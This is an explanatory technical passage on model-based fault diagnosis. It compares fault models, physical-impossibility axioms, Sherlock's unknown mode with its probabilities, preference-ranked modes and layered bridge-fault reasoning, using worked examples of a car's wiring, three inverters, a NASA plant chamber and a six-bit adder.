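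{Wire1, Wire5} was among the 22 minimal diagnoses of the weak model, and Struss uses it as an example of a diagnosis that nobody would want to accept as plausible. It looks absurd for the same reason as {battery, head lights}: with those parts broken, the head lights shouldn't shine. A lamp without power can't shine, but a broken wire can carry power if it touches something live. The list of fault modes excludes both diagnoses, {battery, head lights} because it is physically impossible and {Wire1, Wire5} only because the modeler didn't anticipate such contact.

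The modeler can add the short circuit to the list once someone has thought of it. A fault mode with unspecified behavior would cover every unforeseen fault, but Struss points out that no observation can refute such a mode, so the program could no longer rule out a fault in the head lights or any other component.

### Physical impossibility: stating what can never happen

Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl proposed leaving out the list of faults. The modeler instead writes down situations that cannot occur whatever condition the components are in. In Struss's version for the car, head lights without voltage are never lit:

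shining(head lights) → voltage(head lights)

This sentence does not contain the abnormality predicate AB, so it applies to working lamps, burnt-out lamps and lamps with faults that no one has ever seen.

Writers can easily confuse physical impossibility with physical negation, because the names are similar and both rule out a lamp shining without power. Struss credits physical impossibility to Friedrich and colleagues and describes it as an alternative to his own proposal, physical negation. The difference matters in practice because physical negation needs a complete list of faults, while an impossibility axiom only has to be true.

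Conflicts 3 and 4 began with the inference that the head lights shine and are working, so they have voltage. With the new axiom, the program can infer the voltage from the light alone. The head lights drop out of both conflicts, which become {Wire5, Wire6, rear lights} and {Wire5, Wire6, Wire3, Wire4, starter}. A component that belongs to no conflict cannot belong to a minimal diagnosis, so the five minimal diagnoses that include the head lights disappear:

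- 3 of the 9 pairs, which combine the head lights with the battery, Wire1 or Wire2
- 2 of the 6 diagnoses that include the starter and either Wire3 or Wire4

That leaves 6 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 17 diagnoses. {Wire1, Wire5} is one of them, so a mechanic can still find the unusual short circuit.

Struss shows, however, that physical negation shrinks conflict 3 in exactly the same way, by clearing the head lights. If the modeler had given GDE+ a fault model for the head lights and left all other faults unrestricted, it would have produced the same 17 minimal diagnoses, including the true one. GDE+ lost {Wire1, Wire5} because its list of wire faults was closed, whereas the single impossibility axiom keeps that diagnosis because it doesn't restrict wires.

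The two methods still treat the head lights differently. Suppose a loose contact makes them flicker, and they happen to be on when the mechanic looks. Physical negation rules out a fault in them, because the only lamp fault it lists is never shining. The impossibility axiom allows a faulty lamp to shine as long as it has voltage, so {rear lights, starter, head lights} remains a diagnosis, though not a minimal one.

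More generally, the theorem that every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis still holds when we add axioms that don't contain AB. So impossibility axioms restrict what broken parts can do, as fault models do, but the minimal diagnoses still determine all the others. The drawback is that we can never prove from these axioms alone that a component works.

### How many impossibilities to state

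Seventeen diagnoses are still a lot, and some are no better than the pair that the axiom removed. For example, {battery, Wire5} requires the broken wire to produce the head lights' voltage, because the battery isn't supplying any. To exclude this, the modeler could add another axiom that no lamp in the car shines unless the battery supplies voltage. Shining head lights then imply a live battery, and the battery drops out of conflicts 1 and 2. Thirteen minimal diagnoses remain, including {Wire1, Wire5}, because the short circuit draws its power from the battery.

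A modeler who wants a single answer might add the rule that the end of a wire farther from the battery never has voltage unless the nearer end does. Then, because the head lights are shining, the rear lights and the starter must have voltage too. The only diagnosis left is {rear lights, starter}. The rule has again excluded the true diagnosis, because the far end of the broken Wire5 gets its voltage from the live lead.

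| Model | Minimal diagnoses | All diagnoses, out of 1,024 | {Wire1, Wire5} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior only | 22 | 886 | kept |
| … and no lamp shines without voltage | 17 | 820 | kept |
| … and no lamp shines unless the battery supplies voltage | 13 | 760 | kept |
| … and voltage reaches the far end of a wire only through the near end | 1 | 256 | excluded |
| GDE+ with one fault mode for each component | 1 | 1 | excluded |

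A false impossibility axiom does the same harm as an incomplete list of faults. Struss requires a model to be consistent with every situation that the real device can get into. He advises modelers to be conservative, such as by assuming the widest tolerances, and to include situations outside a component's intended use, such as the higher voltage that a defective transformer might cause. They need not cover superconductivity in ordinary circuits. The lamp axiom meets this requirement, but the wire axiom does not. It looks like a law of physics, but it describes a wire only under normal conditions, when nothing else touches it.

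The battery axiom is also flawed because it holds for this car but not for every car with two batteries. Struss requires a component's description to be independent of its surroundings, so that a modeler can reuse it in another device. For example, the description of a pipe connected to a one-way check valve must still cover reverse flow, because the valve may break. An axiom that ties every lamp in the car to one battery makes a rule about lamps depend on the car's wiring, and the old rules of thumb had the same flaw.

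It is not always obvious which form a modeler is using. To rule out the diagnosis that the battery is dead and a faulty lamp is shining, Iwanowski adds the rule that a faulty lamp is dark if both its terminals are at the supply voltage, since there is then no voltage difference to drive it. A working lamp is dark under the same conditions, so the two rules together amount to an impossibility axiom, even though the added rule looks like a fault model because it mentions the faulty state. The rules don't determine whether a faulty lamp shines when there is a voltage difference across it.

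Collins tried a more ambitious approach in his thesis, which is about systems whose quantities vary continuously. He models the broken device with a general theory of the physical processes in its domain, without explicit fault models. Such a theory of electricity would cover a wire touching a live lead even if nobody had listed that fault, because current flows wherever there is a conducting path from a source. The modeler still has to anticipate the kind of process that went wrong and include it in the theory, but there are fewer kinds of process than kinds of fault.

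### What fault models cost to compute

Fault models also make diagnosis slower, partly because m fault modes per component raise the number of possible assignments from 2ⁿ to (m + 1)ⁿ. With one fault mode for each of its ten parts, the car has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, the same number as without fault models. If the modeler gives each of the six wires a second fault mode, for the short circuit, the number rises to 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664.

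A program need not try every assignment, so the number of assignments doesn't by itself determine how hard the problem is. The known results concern Horn theories, in which each rule derives at most one conclusion from a list of conditions. Programs can check these theories for contradictions quickly. Friedrich and colleagues proved that the time needed to find a first diagnosis in such a theory grows only polynomially with the size of the problem with impossibility axioms, but exponentially in the worst case with fault models. Finding all the diagnoses takes exponential time in the worst case with either method, although they found the axioms more efficient there too.

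The superset theorem suggests why finding the first diagnosis takes so little computation. A solver can start by labeling every component as failed. In a weak model, with or without impossibility axioms, this labeling is a diagnosis if any exists. The solver then relabels the components as working one at a time, undoing any change that causes a contradiction. After one pass, which takes ten checks for the car, the components still labeled as failed form a minimal diagnosis.

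With fault models, the procedure fails at its first step. "Everything has failed" is no longer a diagnosis of the car, because broken headlights would be dark and these are lit. The program therefore has no guaranteed diagnosis from which to work downward, and in the worst case it must search through combinations of modes.

A diagnosis that takes little computation to find may not be a good one. The pass through the weak model of the car ends with {rear lights, starter} if the program restores those two last, and with {battery, head lights} if it restores the battery and the head lights last. SAFARI, a randomized algorithm by Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2010), makes a similar trade-off for models in which a fault can be any deviation from normal behavior. It gives up the guarantee of finding the best diagnoses but runs several orders of magnitude faster. Struss objects to programs that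 return a single arbitrary solution, because a mechanic needs the diagnoses that matter for the repair.

Computing every diagnosis isn't a sensible goal either, as another of Struss's examples shows. Seventeen identical components are connected in a row. Each receives a number and passes it on unchanged if it is working, or adds or subtracts 1 if it has failed. The first component receives 0 and the last one outputs 1.

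If the model describes only correct behavior, there is one conflict, which contains all 17 components. Any nonempty set of failures is then a diagnosis, so there are 131,071 diagnoses, but the 17 with a single failure determine all the rest. Adding the two fault modes rules out every set with an even number of failures, because an even number can't produce a difference of 1. That leaves the 65,536 sets with an odd number of failures.

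The fault models have halved the number of diagnoses, but the diagnoses can no longer be described briefly. Changing the status of any one component turns an odd number of failures into an even one, so even the kernel diagnoses, which specify as few components as possible, have to specify all 17. To find all the conflicts, a program would have to check all 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) complete assignments of modes.

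But a technician would want to see only the 17 single failures. Struss concludes that programs with fault models should search for diagnoses in order of importance and use each conflict they find to skip the assignments it rules out.

### Relaxing a strong model to a weak one

Feldman and colleagues found a way to avoid some of the extra work. Their program splits a strong model into a weak part that describes correct behavior and a part that describes faults. It finds a diagnosis using only the weak part, works out the unmeasured values, and checks the diagnosis and those values against the fault descriptions. If the fault descriptions contradict the diagnosis, the program discards it and tries the next one. This doesn't let in any false diagnoses, because adding sentences to a model can only eliminate diagnoses.

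For the car, the weak part would yield the 22 minimal diagnoses, and the check against the fault models would discard 21 of them. If the check ever discarded every diagnosis, the program could still show them to the mechanic as possibilities if the list of faults is incomplete.

The algorithm fills in the unmeasured values of a digital circuit by assuming that each failed gate outputs the opposite of the correct value, which is the alibi principle again. This assumption is safe for a minimal diagnosis, because if a gate in it could have given the correct output, that gate could have counted as working and the diagnosis would not have been minimal. The assumption can be wrong for a larger diagnosis, which may include a failed gate that happens to give the correct output.

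How much time the method saves depends on the fault descriptions. If each is a simple statement such as "the output is 0", the time for the final check grows only in proportion to the number of variables. If a fault description can be any logical formula, the problem is as hard as before.

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on ISCAS85, a standard set of ten digital circuits with between 160 and 3,512 components. For each circuit, they generated 100 double faults in which neither fault masked the other, and counted the diagnoses with the fewest failures. They then timed the search for the first ten diagnoses in a strong model, both with a conventional algorithm that searches the strong model directly and with relaxation. The results for six of the ten circuits show the range.

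| Circuit | Components | Mean smallest diagnoses, weak model | Mean smallest diagnoses, stuck-at-0 model | Direct search (seconds) | With relaxation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 165.8 | 66.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| c499 | 202 | 214.1 | 36.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| c880 | 383 | 1,032.5 | 217.9 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| c5315 | 2,307 | 6,202.1 | 1,591.6 | 712.9 | 94.8 |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 8,526.1 | 1,083.1 | 2,240 | 412.8 |
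| c7552 | 3,512 | 23,641.2 | 6,168.9 | 915.1 | 212.1 |

Relaxation made the search between 1.2 and 7.5 times as fast on the ten full circuits. The largest gain came on c5315, where the time fell from about 12 minutes to a minute and a half. But the tests don't measure the effect of a longer list of faults. Each gate in the strong models had a single fault mode, stuck at 0 in one version and stuck at 1 in another, so there were no more assignments to consider than in the weak model.

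Another of the paper's headline figures is doubtful. According to the abstract, relaxation made the conflicts 28% smaller on average, which would help because smaller conflicts rule out more candidates. But the ratios in the paper give an average reduction of 8% or 9%. Only c6288, reputedly the hardest circuit in the set, shows a reduction of 30% or more.

The number of diagnoses roughly measures how much a fault model narrows the search. Across the full circuits, the two stuck-at models left on average about a quarter as many diagnoses as the weak model. That reduction is useful, but it still leaves thousands of candidates for c7552, whereas GDE+ gave a single answer for the car.

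In the same experiment, 32 of the 100 observations for c499 had no stuck-at-0 diagnosis. Feldman and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the circuits, with fewer components, and eight of the ten had observations that the stuck-at-0 model could not explain, including 64 for the reduced c499. When there is no diagnosis, the user at least knows that the model doesn't cover the fault. In the other nine full circuits, every observation had at least one stuck-at-0 diagnosis, but the published counts don't show whether those diagnoses included the actual faults.

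## Three inverters: known fault modes plus an unknown one

In the car example, a closed list of faults could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but adding a fault with unspecified behavior would have kept the program from clearing any component. De Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock includes such a fault but gives it a low probability. An unforeseen fault therefore remains possible, but it ranks below the known faults until measurements rule those out.

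### Modes and their probabilities

Sherlock describes each component by its behavioral modes, the named ways it can behave, correct or faulty. A valve might be open, closed, clogged or leaky. Every component also has an unknown mode, U, which predicts nothing, so no observation can contradict it. De Kleer and Williams treat GDE as a special case in which each component has two modes, a good one and a faulty one with unspecified behavior. L. J. Holtzblatt's program GMODS had already extended GDE with modes in 1988, but by their account it could not handle unexpected failures and did not use probabilities.

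The worked example has three inverters in a row. A feeds B through wire X, and B feeds C through wire Y. Each inverter has four modes, with the following prior probabilities (those before any measurement).

| Mode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

C tends to fail the other way because it is designed differently, to drive a load outside the circuit. Each column adds up to 1 because the modes stand for distinct physical conditions and a component is in exactly one of them. Two conditions can still produce the same behavior, and an inverter in its unknown mode may happen to give correct outputs.

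A candidate assigns one of four modes to each of the three inverters, so there are 4³ = 64 candidates. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, which they admit is sometimes unfounded, and multiply the probabilities of the three modes. The probability that all three inverters work is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The probability that B is stuck at 1 and the others work is 0.99 × 0.008 × 0.99, or about 0.0078. Combinations of faults are much less likely. *Model-based Monitoring* (Williams, 2006), a set of lecture slides on Sherlock, gives a probability of about 0.00006 for A stuck at 1 and C stuck at 0.

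### One wrong output

The technician sets the input to 0. If every inverter works, X is 1, Y is 0 and the output is 1, but the technician measures an output of 0. Sherlock updates the probability of each candidate C with Bayes' rule:

p(C | x = v) = p(x = v | C) × p(C) / p(x = v)

Here x = v means that the technician has measured the value v at point x. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The other new term, p(x = v | C), measures how well the candidate predicted the value:

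- It is 1 if the candidate predicts v, given the earlier measurements.
- It is 0 if the candidate contradicts v.
- Otherwise it is 1/m, where m is the number of values that x could have. In a digital circuit, m is 2.

The third line assumes that every value is equally likely when a candidate makes no prediction. De Kleer and Williams call this assumption "sometimes invalid". It favors candidates that predict a measurement over those that merely allow it.

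The candidate in which everything works predicts an output of 1, so its probability drops to 0. The candidate in which only A fails, stuck at 1, also drops to 0 because X should be 1 anyway. Six candidates with a single failure remain.

| Failure (the other two inverters work) | Prior | Factor | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 0.00784 | 1 | 0.432 |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.00784 | 1 | 0.432 |
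| A stuck at 0 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.054 |
| A unknown | 0.00098 | ½ | 0.027 |
| B unknown | 0.00098 | ½ | 0.027 |
| C unknown | 0.00098 | ½ | 0.027 |

The last column ignores double and triple failures, which are numerous but together have a probability of only 1.4%. Of the 64 candidates, 42 are consistent with the measurement, and 29 of those include at least one unknown mode. Those 29 account for about 8% of the probability. Williams's slides make the general point that unknown modes make the number of diagnoses grow exponentially, but that those diagnoses account for a small fraction of the probability.

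### How much depends on the unknown mode's prior

A manufacturer can count how often its inverters get stuck, but it cannot count faults that nobody has thought of. At best, it could check how many past repairs found a cause that was not on the list. The unknown mode's prior of 0.001 in the example is illustrative, and varying it while keeping the stuck-at priors fixed shows how much it matters.

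| Failure | Unknown prior 0.0001 | Unknown prior 0.001 | Unknown prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.250 |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.250 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Each unknown mode | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.156 |
| All three unknown modes together | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.469 |

The probability that the fault is not on the list ranges from under 1% with the lowest prior to almost 50% with the highest. The circuit and the measurement are the same in both cases, so a user who wants to know how far to trust the list mostly gets back what the modeler assumed.

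The odds among the three known faults stay at 8 to 8 to 1 whatever the guess, and the best next measurement is Y in every column.

### Choosing the next measurement

Sherlock recommends the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. De Kleer and Williams convert the result into a cost, where 0 is an ideal measurement and 1 is a useless one. The costs after the first output are as follows.

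| Measurement | Cost with input 0 | Cost with input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Y | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Output | already measured | 0.89 |

Without fault modes, X and Y would be equally informative. The fault modes make Y the better measurement because it separates the two most probable faults. With the input at 0, Y is 0 if C is stuck at 0, and 1 if B is stuck at 1. If Y is 0, the probability that C is stuck at 0 rises to 0.94, and the remaining 0.06 is the probability of C's unknown mode. If Y is 1, the probabilities are 0.80 for B stuck at 1, 0.10 for A stuck at 0, and 0.05 each for the unknown modes of A and B.

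A workshop that replaces whole inverters doesn't need to know which fault B has. It can tell Sherlock not to distinguish between certain modes, and the program groups the diagnoses and chooses measurements that separate the groups. When Y is 1, the groups are a fault in B, with probability 0.85, and a fault in A, with probability 0.15.

De Kleer and Williams also consider changing the input to 1 before measuring Y, and suppose the output is 0, which is correct. GDE would learn nothing from an output that agrees with its prediction. Sherlock raises the probabilities of C stuck at 0 and B stuck at 1 to 0.450 each and A stuck at 0 to 0.056, and lowers each unknown mode to 0.014. The measurement eliminates no diagnosis, but it shifts the probabilities because all three known faults predicted the 0 and the unknown modes did not.

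### A fault that is not on the list

Now suppose B's output is shorted to its input, so that B passes its input through unchanged. De Kleer and colleagues included this fault in their own inverter example, but it isn't on Sherlock's list. De Kleer and Williams did not work through this case, so the numbers below come from applying their rule and priors to it.

| Input | X | Y | Output | Correct output |
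|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The technician first measures only the circuit's output in the two tests, and both times it equals the input. If the program had a closed list, with only the good mode and the two stuck-at modes for each inverter, there would be 27 candidates, and none would fit both results. A stuck inverter anywhere in the row makes the output constant, and without one the output is always the opposite of the input. After the first test, such a program would assign B and C a fault probability of 0.47 each. After the second, it would have no diagnosis. De Kleer and Williams complained that early diagnostic programs either started making useless measurements at this point or stopped.

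Sherlock still has 21 candidates, and each includes at least one unknown mode. The three in which a single inverter is in its unknown mode have a probability of 0.33 each, and the other 18 total about 0.01. After Sherlock refutes its known faults, its diagnosis is about as specific as GDE's would be, because any of the three inverters could have failed.

From here the search proceeds as in a weak model. The technician sets the input back to 0 and measures Y, which is 1. If only C had failed, A and B would have made Y 0, so C is no longer a single-fault suspect. The technician then measures X, which is also 1. If only A had failed, X would have to be 0 for B and C to produce the observed output. The only single fault left is B in its unknown mode, with a probability of about 98%. B has also failed in all the other remaining candidates, because a working inverter cannot output 1 when its input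 is 1.

Sherlock can't name the short. But if the technician also measures X and Y with the input at 1, he or she will find that both are 0, which rules out every listed mode for B. A person can see from the four values that B copies its input.

The order of the measurements matters, though. Sherlock would have recommended measuring Y right after the first output, and Y = 1 gives "B stuck at 1" a probability of 0.80. One of the program's usual settings lets it stop searching once its diagnoses cover 75% of the probability, so it could have reported this fault alone. Replacing B would still repair the circuit, but someone who needs to know how B will behave on the next input would get the wrong answer, as with the two-fault model that called a stuck inverter "shorted".

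### The dispute over the unknown mode

The argument for an unknown mode is that failures are often novel. *Model-based Diagnosis* (Williams, 2004), another set of lecture slides, gives as examples the lost NASA missions Mars Observer, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2.

According to de Kleer and Williams, Struss argued against both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities, and preferred inference rules that bring in fault modes only when needed. Struss points out that because the unknown mode blocks exoneration, the other fault models don't affect which components remain suspects.

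De Kleer and colleagues concede that the clauses that mention the unknown mode, U, "convey no information" from a purely logical point of view. In their example of two inverters, the closed list of faults ruled out a double failure, and adding U allows it again.

They prove that this holds for Sherlock in general. Its models meet a condition that they call *limited knowledge of abnormal behavior*: if the observations allow a component to have failed, adding it to the failed components of any diagnosis never causes a contradiction. So even with fault models, every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis, unless it adds a component that was directly observed to be sound. Sherlock's fault models help only through the probabilities, because logic alone doesn't let it narrow down which sets of components may have failed any further than GDE can.

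That gain can be large. Suppose a single inverter with the same priors as A gives the correct output for an input of 0 and then for an input of 1. An inverter stuck at either value would fail one of the tests, and the unknown mode gets a factor of ½ for each test. The probability that the inverter has failed drops from 1% to 0.025%. If the model had only a good mode and an unspecified faulty one with a prior of 1%, it would drop to 0.25%. Listing the known faults therefore makes the remaining probability of failure ten times smaller.

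The factor of ½ is the weak point because it assumes that an inverter with an unforeseen fault gives correct outputs only by luck, whereas many real faults show up rarely. Suppose an unforeseen fault affects one test in a hundred. An inverter with this fault would pass ten tests in a row about 90% of the time. Yet after ten correct outputs, Sherlock divides the weight of the unknown mode by 1,024, so it would rule out the fault far too quickly. De Kleer and Williams also rely on the unknown mode to cover faults that change from one test to the next, including intermittent faults, for which this assumption is least reliable.

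An unknown mode also doesn't distinguish impossible faults from possible ones missing from the list. With an unknown mode for every part of the car, Sherlock would keep both {battery, head lights} and {Wire1, Wire5} as low-probability diagnoses. To rule out only the first, it would need further knowledge, such as the axiom that no lamp shines without voltage.

### Ranking the unknown mode last

Dressler and Struss later found a way to include an unknown mode without guessing its probability. As Struss describes it, the modeler ranks each component's modes by preference, always with the correct mode first and the unknown mode last. In between, a burnt-out bulb might come before a bulb with its pin shorted to ground, because the short is much rarer.

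The order becomes a set of default rules, which let a program assume something as long as nothing contradicts it. The program first assumes a component works. It assumes a particular fault only after it has refuted every mode the modeler prefers to that fault, given what it assumes about the other components. A diagnosis is *preferred* if no other diagnosis is at least as good for every component and better for at least one. Dressler and Struss implemented this as the Default-based Diagnosis Engine (DDE).

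For the three inverters, suppose the modeler ranks the two stuck-at modes equally, below "good" and above "unknown". After the first output, DDE would have three preferred diagnoses: A stuck at 0, B stuck at 1 and C stuck at 0. The unknown modes do not appear, because each inverter has a listed fault that explains the output. After the two tests of the shorted B, no listed fault explains both outputs, and the three preferred diagnoses each have one inverter in its unknown mode. Sherlock finds the same suspects, and DDE's result does not depend on any guess about unforeseen faults.

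DDE's preferences apply only within a component, so it can't compare components or rank A as the least likely of the three suspects. It also ranks every listed fault above the same component's unknown mode, however rare the listed fault is. If A were stuck at 0 only once in 10,000 cases, Sherlock would rate A's unknown mode five times as likely as the listed fault after the first output, but DDE would still consider only the listed fault.

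Struss notes that an unknown mode prevents exoneration in DDE too, so ranking it last does not answer his own objection. The ranking only changes which diagnoses the program examines first. By 2008, he had also described failure probabilities as a refinement of such preferences, since they put the modes of different components on one scale.

### Searching only the leading diagnoses

De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits ranging from three inverters to arithmetic units with 400 gates and four modes per gate. Such a unit has 4⁴⁰⁰ candidates, a number with 241 digits. No program can examine them all, so Sherlock concentrates on a few *leading diagnoses*, which it selects by four rules:

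- Every leading diagnosis is more probable than every diagnosis left out.
- There are usually at most five, plus any that roughly tie with the fifth.
- The program ignores candidates that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best one.
- The leading diagnoses need not cover more than about 75% of the total probability.

The program needs the conflicts to identify the leading diagnoses, but it needs a way to choose which candidates to examine if it is to find the conflicts without exploring everything. It resolves this circularity with a best-first search that uses each candidate's prior as an upper limit on its score. The limit is safe because the update rule never multiplies by more than 1, and rescaling doesn't change the order of the candidates.

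For the three inverters, the search begins with the candidate in which everything works, which scores 0.97. It predicts the wrong output, so the program records a conflict and moves on to the three candidates that score 0.0078. Inverter A stuck at 1 contradicts the output, while B stuck at 1 and C stuck at 0 fit. The next six candidates score 0.00098. Two of them contradict the output, inverter A stuck at 0 fits, and the three unknown modes fit with their scores halved to 0.00049. The best candidates left are double failures that score at most 0.00006, so the search can stop. It has six leading diagnoses instead of five because the three unknown modes tie.

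The program also skips computing predictions that hold in none of the candidates it is examining. De Kleer and Williams say these shortcuts do not change the set of leading diagnoses or their relative probabilities.

The result also depends on the prior guessed for unforeseen faults. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, each unknown mode would be 160 times less probable than the best diagnosis, so the hundredfold rule would drop it and the technician would see only known faults. The unknown modes would return once measurements refuted the known faults, because the set of leading diagnoses changes as evidence arrives. A model with only known fault modes would have no diagnosis left at that point.

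### Unknown modes in continuous systems

In a digital circuit, a component in its unknown mode can output a 0 or a 1. A valve or a chemical process can have any of a continuous range of values, and sensors add noise to them. Hofbaur and Williams (2002), in *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes*, extended the idea to such systems. Each component has a set of modes, and each known mode has equations for how quantities such as flow or concentration change over time. The program follows several hypotheses about the modes at once. For each one, it runs a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts the next sensor readings and then corrects its estimate with the actual readings. It scores the hypothesis by

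P = exp(−½ rᵀS⁻¹r)

where r is the list of differences between the actual and predicted readings, and S describes how large those differences should be, given the noise. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the differences grow.

A component in its unknown mode has no equations, so the program can't build a filter for the whole system. Hofbaur and Williams divide the system at its sensors instead. Suppose three components are connected in a row, and sensors measure the outputs of the second and third. If the first is in its unknown mode, the program can't determine the second's input, so it stops estimating the second. But a sensor measures the second's output, which is also the third's input. The program uses that reading, allows for the sensor's noise, and continues to estimate the third.

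The score for the whole system is the product of the scores of its parts. When the program can't estimate a part's score, it uses the upper limit, 1. An unknown mode therefore loses no weight when it fails to predict a measurement, whereas Sherlock's rule halves its weight in a digital circuit. Only the low probability of entering the unknown mode, which the modeler again chooses, keeps it from beating every other explanation.

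Hofbaur and Williams tested the method on a simulation of a plant growth chamber from BIO-Plex, a NASA facility for testing life support systems for Mars. Two regulators supply carbon dioxide to the chamber, and a control system holds the concentration at 1,200 parts per million. The model has six components and about 15,000 combinations of modes. First, one regulator slowly drifts open. This fault is hard to list in advance because nobody knows which way a regulator will drift, or how fast. Later, a quarter of the lighting fails, which is a listed fault.

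| Minute | What happens in the simulation | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Regulator 2 starts to drift | |
| 727 | | Regulator 2 is in its unknown mode |
| 769 | | Regulator 2 is stuck open |
| about 800 | Regulator 2 reaches its limit | |
| 900 | A quarter of the lighting fails | |
| 904 | | The lighting fault is present |
| 1100 | Regulator 2 is working again | |
| 1101 | | Regulator 2 is working |
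| 1300 | The lighting is working again | |
| 1301 | | The lighting is working |

The program detected the unlisted fault after 27 minutes, while the control system was still compensating for most of the fault's effect on the chamber. The program could keep estimating everything else in the meantime because sensors measure the flow from each regulator. This was a single simulated run, which is too little to estimate how often the program misses faults or raises false alarms.

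At minute 769, about half an hour before the regulator reached its limit, the program changed its diagnosis to "stuck open". This was not yet correct because the regulator was still moving, but its flow was close enough to that of the listed fault for the program to select it.

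## A solder bridge and a printer: faults that belong to no component

An unknown mode lets a valve or an inverter fail in any way, but the fault must still be in a part on the modeler's list. GDE has the same limit, and it also takes the connections between parts as given. Some devices fail even though every part on the list works.

### An adder that gets 0 + 4 right and 4 + 0 wrong

Davis (1983), in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, worked through such a fault in a circuit that adds two six-bit numbers. The circuit has six slices, one for each binary digit. Each slice adds its digit from both numbers and the carry from the slice to its right. A technician enters 21 + 19 and gets 36 instead of 40.

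| | Slice 5 | Slice 4 | Slice 3 | Slice 2 | Slice 1 | Slice 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct sum, 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured sum, 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slice 2 put out a 1 instead of a 0, and slice 3 received no carry. Davis's program first assumes that only one part has failed, and it finds three possible causes. Slice 2 may be broken, slice 1 may have failed to send its carry, or the input line A2 may have delivered a 0 instead of a 1.

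The technician then enters 1 + 19 and gets 4 instead of 20. This time only the digit from slice 4 is wrong, and the only suspects are slice 4 and its input line B4. No part is a suspect in both tests, so no single failed part explains both results.

GDE allows multiple failures, so it would report no anomaly. Its smallest diagnoses would be the six pairs that combine a suspect from the first test with one from the second, such as slices 2 and 4. But every slice works, and the first wrong sum eliminates the true assignment, in which nothing has failed. A weak model's diagnoses can therefore be wrong, and not just vague, if the fault lies outside its list of parts. Hamscher and Davis warn that such faults typically look like multiple or intermittent failures.

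The actual cause was a splash of solder that joined two wires. In this family of chips, joined wires both carry a 0 if either should, so a 0 on one wire can corrupt the signal on the other. Engineers call this a bridge fault.

### Giving up one assumption at a time

A diagnostic program decides which parts to suspect by following the paths through which one part can affect another. Wires are the obvious paths, but parts can also interact through heat, stray electrical coupling or misplaced solder. Davis saw that a program that considers every possible path cannot rule out any part, whatever the symptom, while one that leaves out a kind of path can never diagnose the faults that use it.

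His solution was to arrange the possibilities in layers and start with the most restrictive:

1. One part fails.
2. A bridge joins two wires.
3. A signal runs backward, from an input.
4. Several parts fail.
5. The timing is wrong.
6. Someone assembled the device incorrectly.
7. The design is wrong.

The program moves to the next layer only when the current one can't explain the measurements. For the adder, it stopped assuming that the circuit diagram was correct and looked for a bridge.

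A diagram can be wrong in countless ways, so the program also needed the pattern that a bridge leaves and the layout of the board. With a bridge, the first wire is wrongly 0 and the second is correctly 0 in one test, and the reverse is true in the other. The layout mattered because Davis assumed that solder joins only neighboring pins on a chip.

Two pairs of the wires that connect whole slices fit the pattern, but neither pair was on neighboring pins. The program then looked inside the slices. Each slice first adds its digits of A and B, then adds the carry to this intermediate sum. Four pairs of wires fit the pattern at this level, and in two of them the wires were neighbors. Either the input line A2 or the intermediate sum in slice 2 could be touching the intermediate sum in slice 4.

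Two more tests located the bridge. The adder gave the right answer for 0 + 4, which ruled out a bridge between the two intermediate sums. It gave 0 for 4 + 0 because slice 4's intermediate sum, which was 0, had pulled A2 down from 1 to 0. Davis chose the tests by hand, and the program did the rest of the diagnosis.

The even-numbered slices share one group of chips on the board and the odd-numbered slices share another, so slices 2 and 4 are in the same group even though they aren't neighbors in the circuit diagram. Davis concluded that a change can be small and local in one description of a device and complicated in another. One drop of solder on the board amounts to an extra AND gate in the diagram, connected to two distant places. So a program should choose a description in which the suspected kind of change is local.

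This success depended on a fault model for connections instead of components. Someone had to know that solder splashes happen, where they happen and what they do to a signal. Davis acknowledged that bent pins at the back of a cabinet can also cause bridges, but his program didn't cover them. Given such a bridge, the program would have run out of candidates in the second layer and might have misdiagnosed several working parts as faulty in the fourth.

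A modeler could try to avoid this by treating the gap between every two wires as a component that fails when something fills it. Hamscher and Davis reject the idea because the number of gaps grows too quickly with the number of wires. A board with 1,000 wires has 499,500 pairs. They prefer to work out possible bridges from the layout when the program needs them.

Interactions are harder to bound than components, because small influences can add up. In Hamscher and Davis's example, any two gates on a chip affect each other too little through the power supply to matter, but all the gates together may draw enough current to make the supply voltage fluctuate. Hamscher and Davis also leave open how a program should order its layers.

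### Engine parts that damage their neighbors

NASA tried the same idea on aircraft. Abbott describes Draphys, a program for diagnosing engine trouble in flight, in *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space*. Suppose a fan blade breaks off and cuts a hydraulic line in the wing. The instruments show abnormal fan speed and hydraulic pressure, but the fan and the hydraulic line are not designed to affect each other, so a program that follows only the intended connections cannot explain both.

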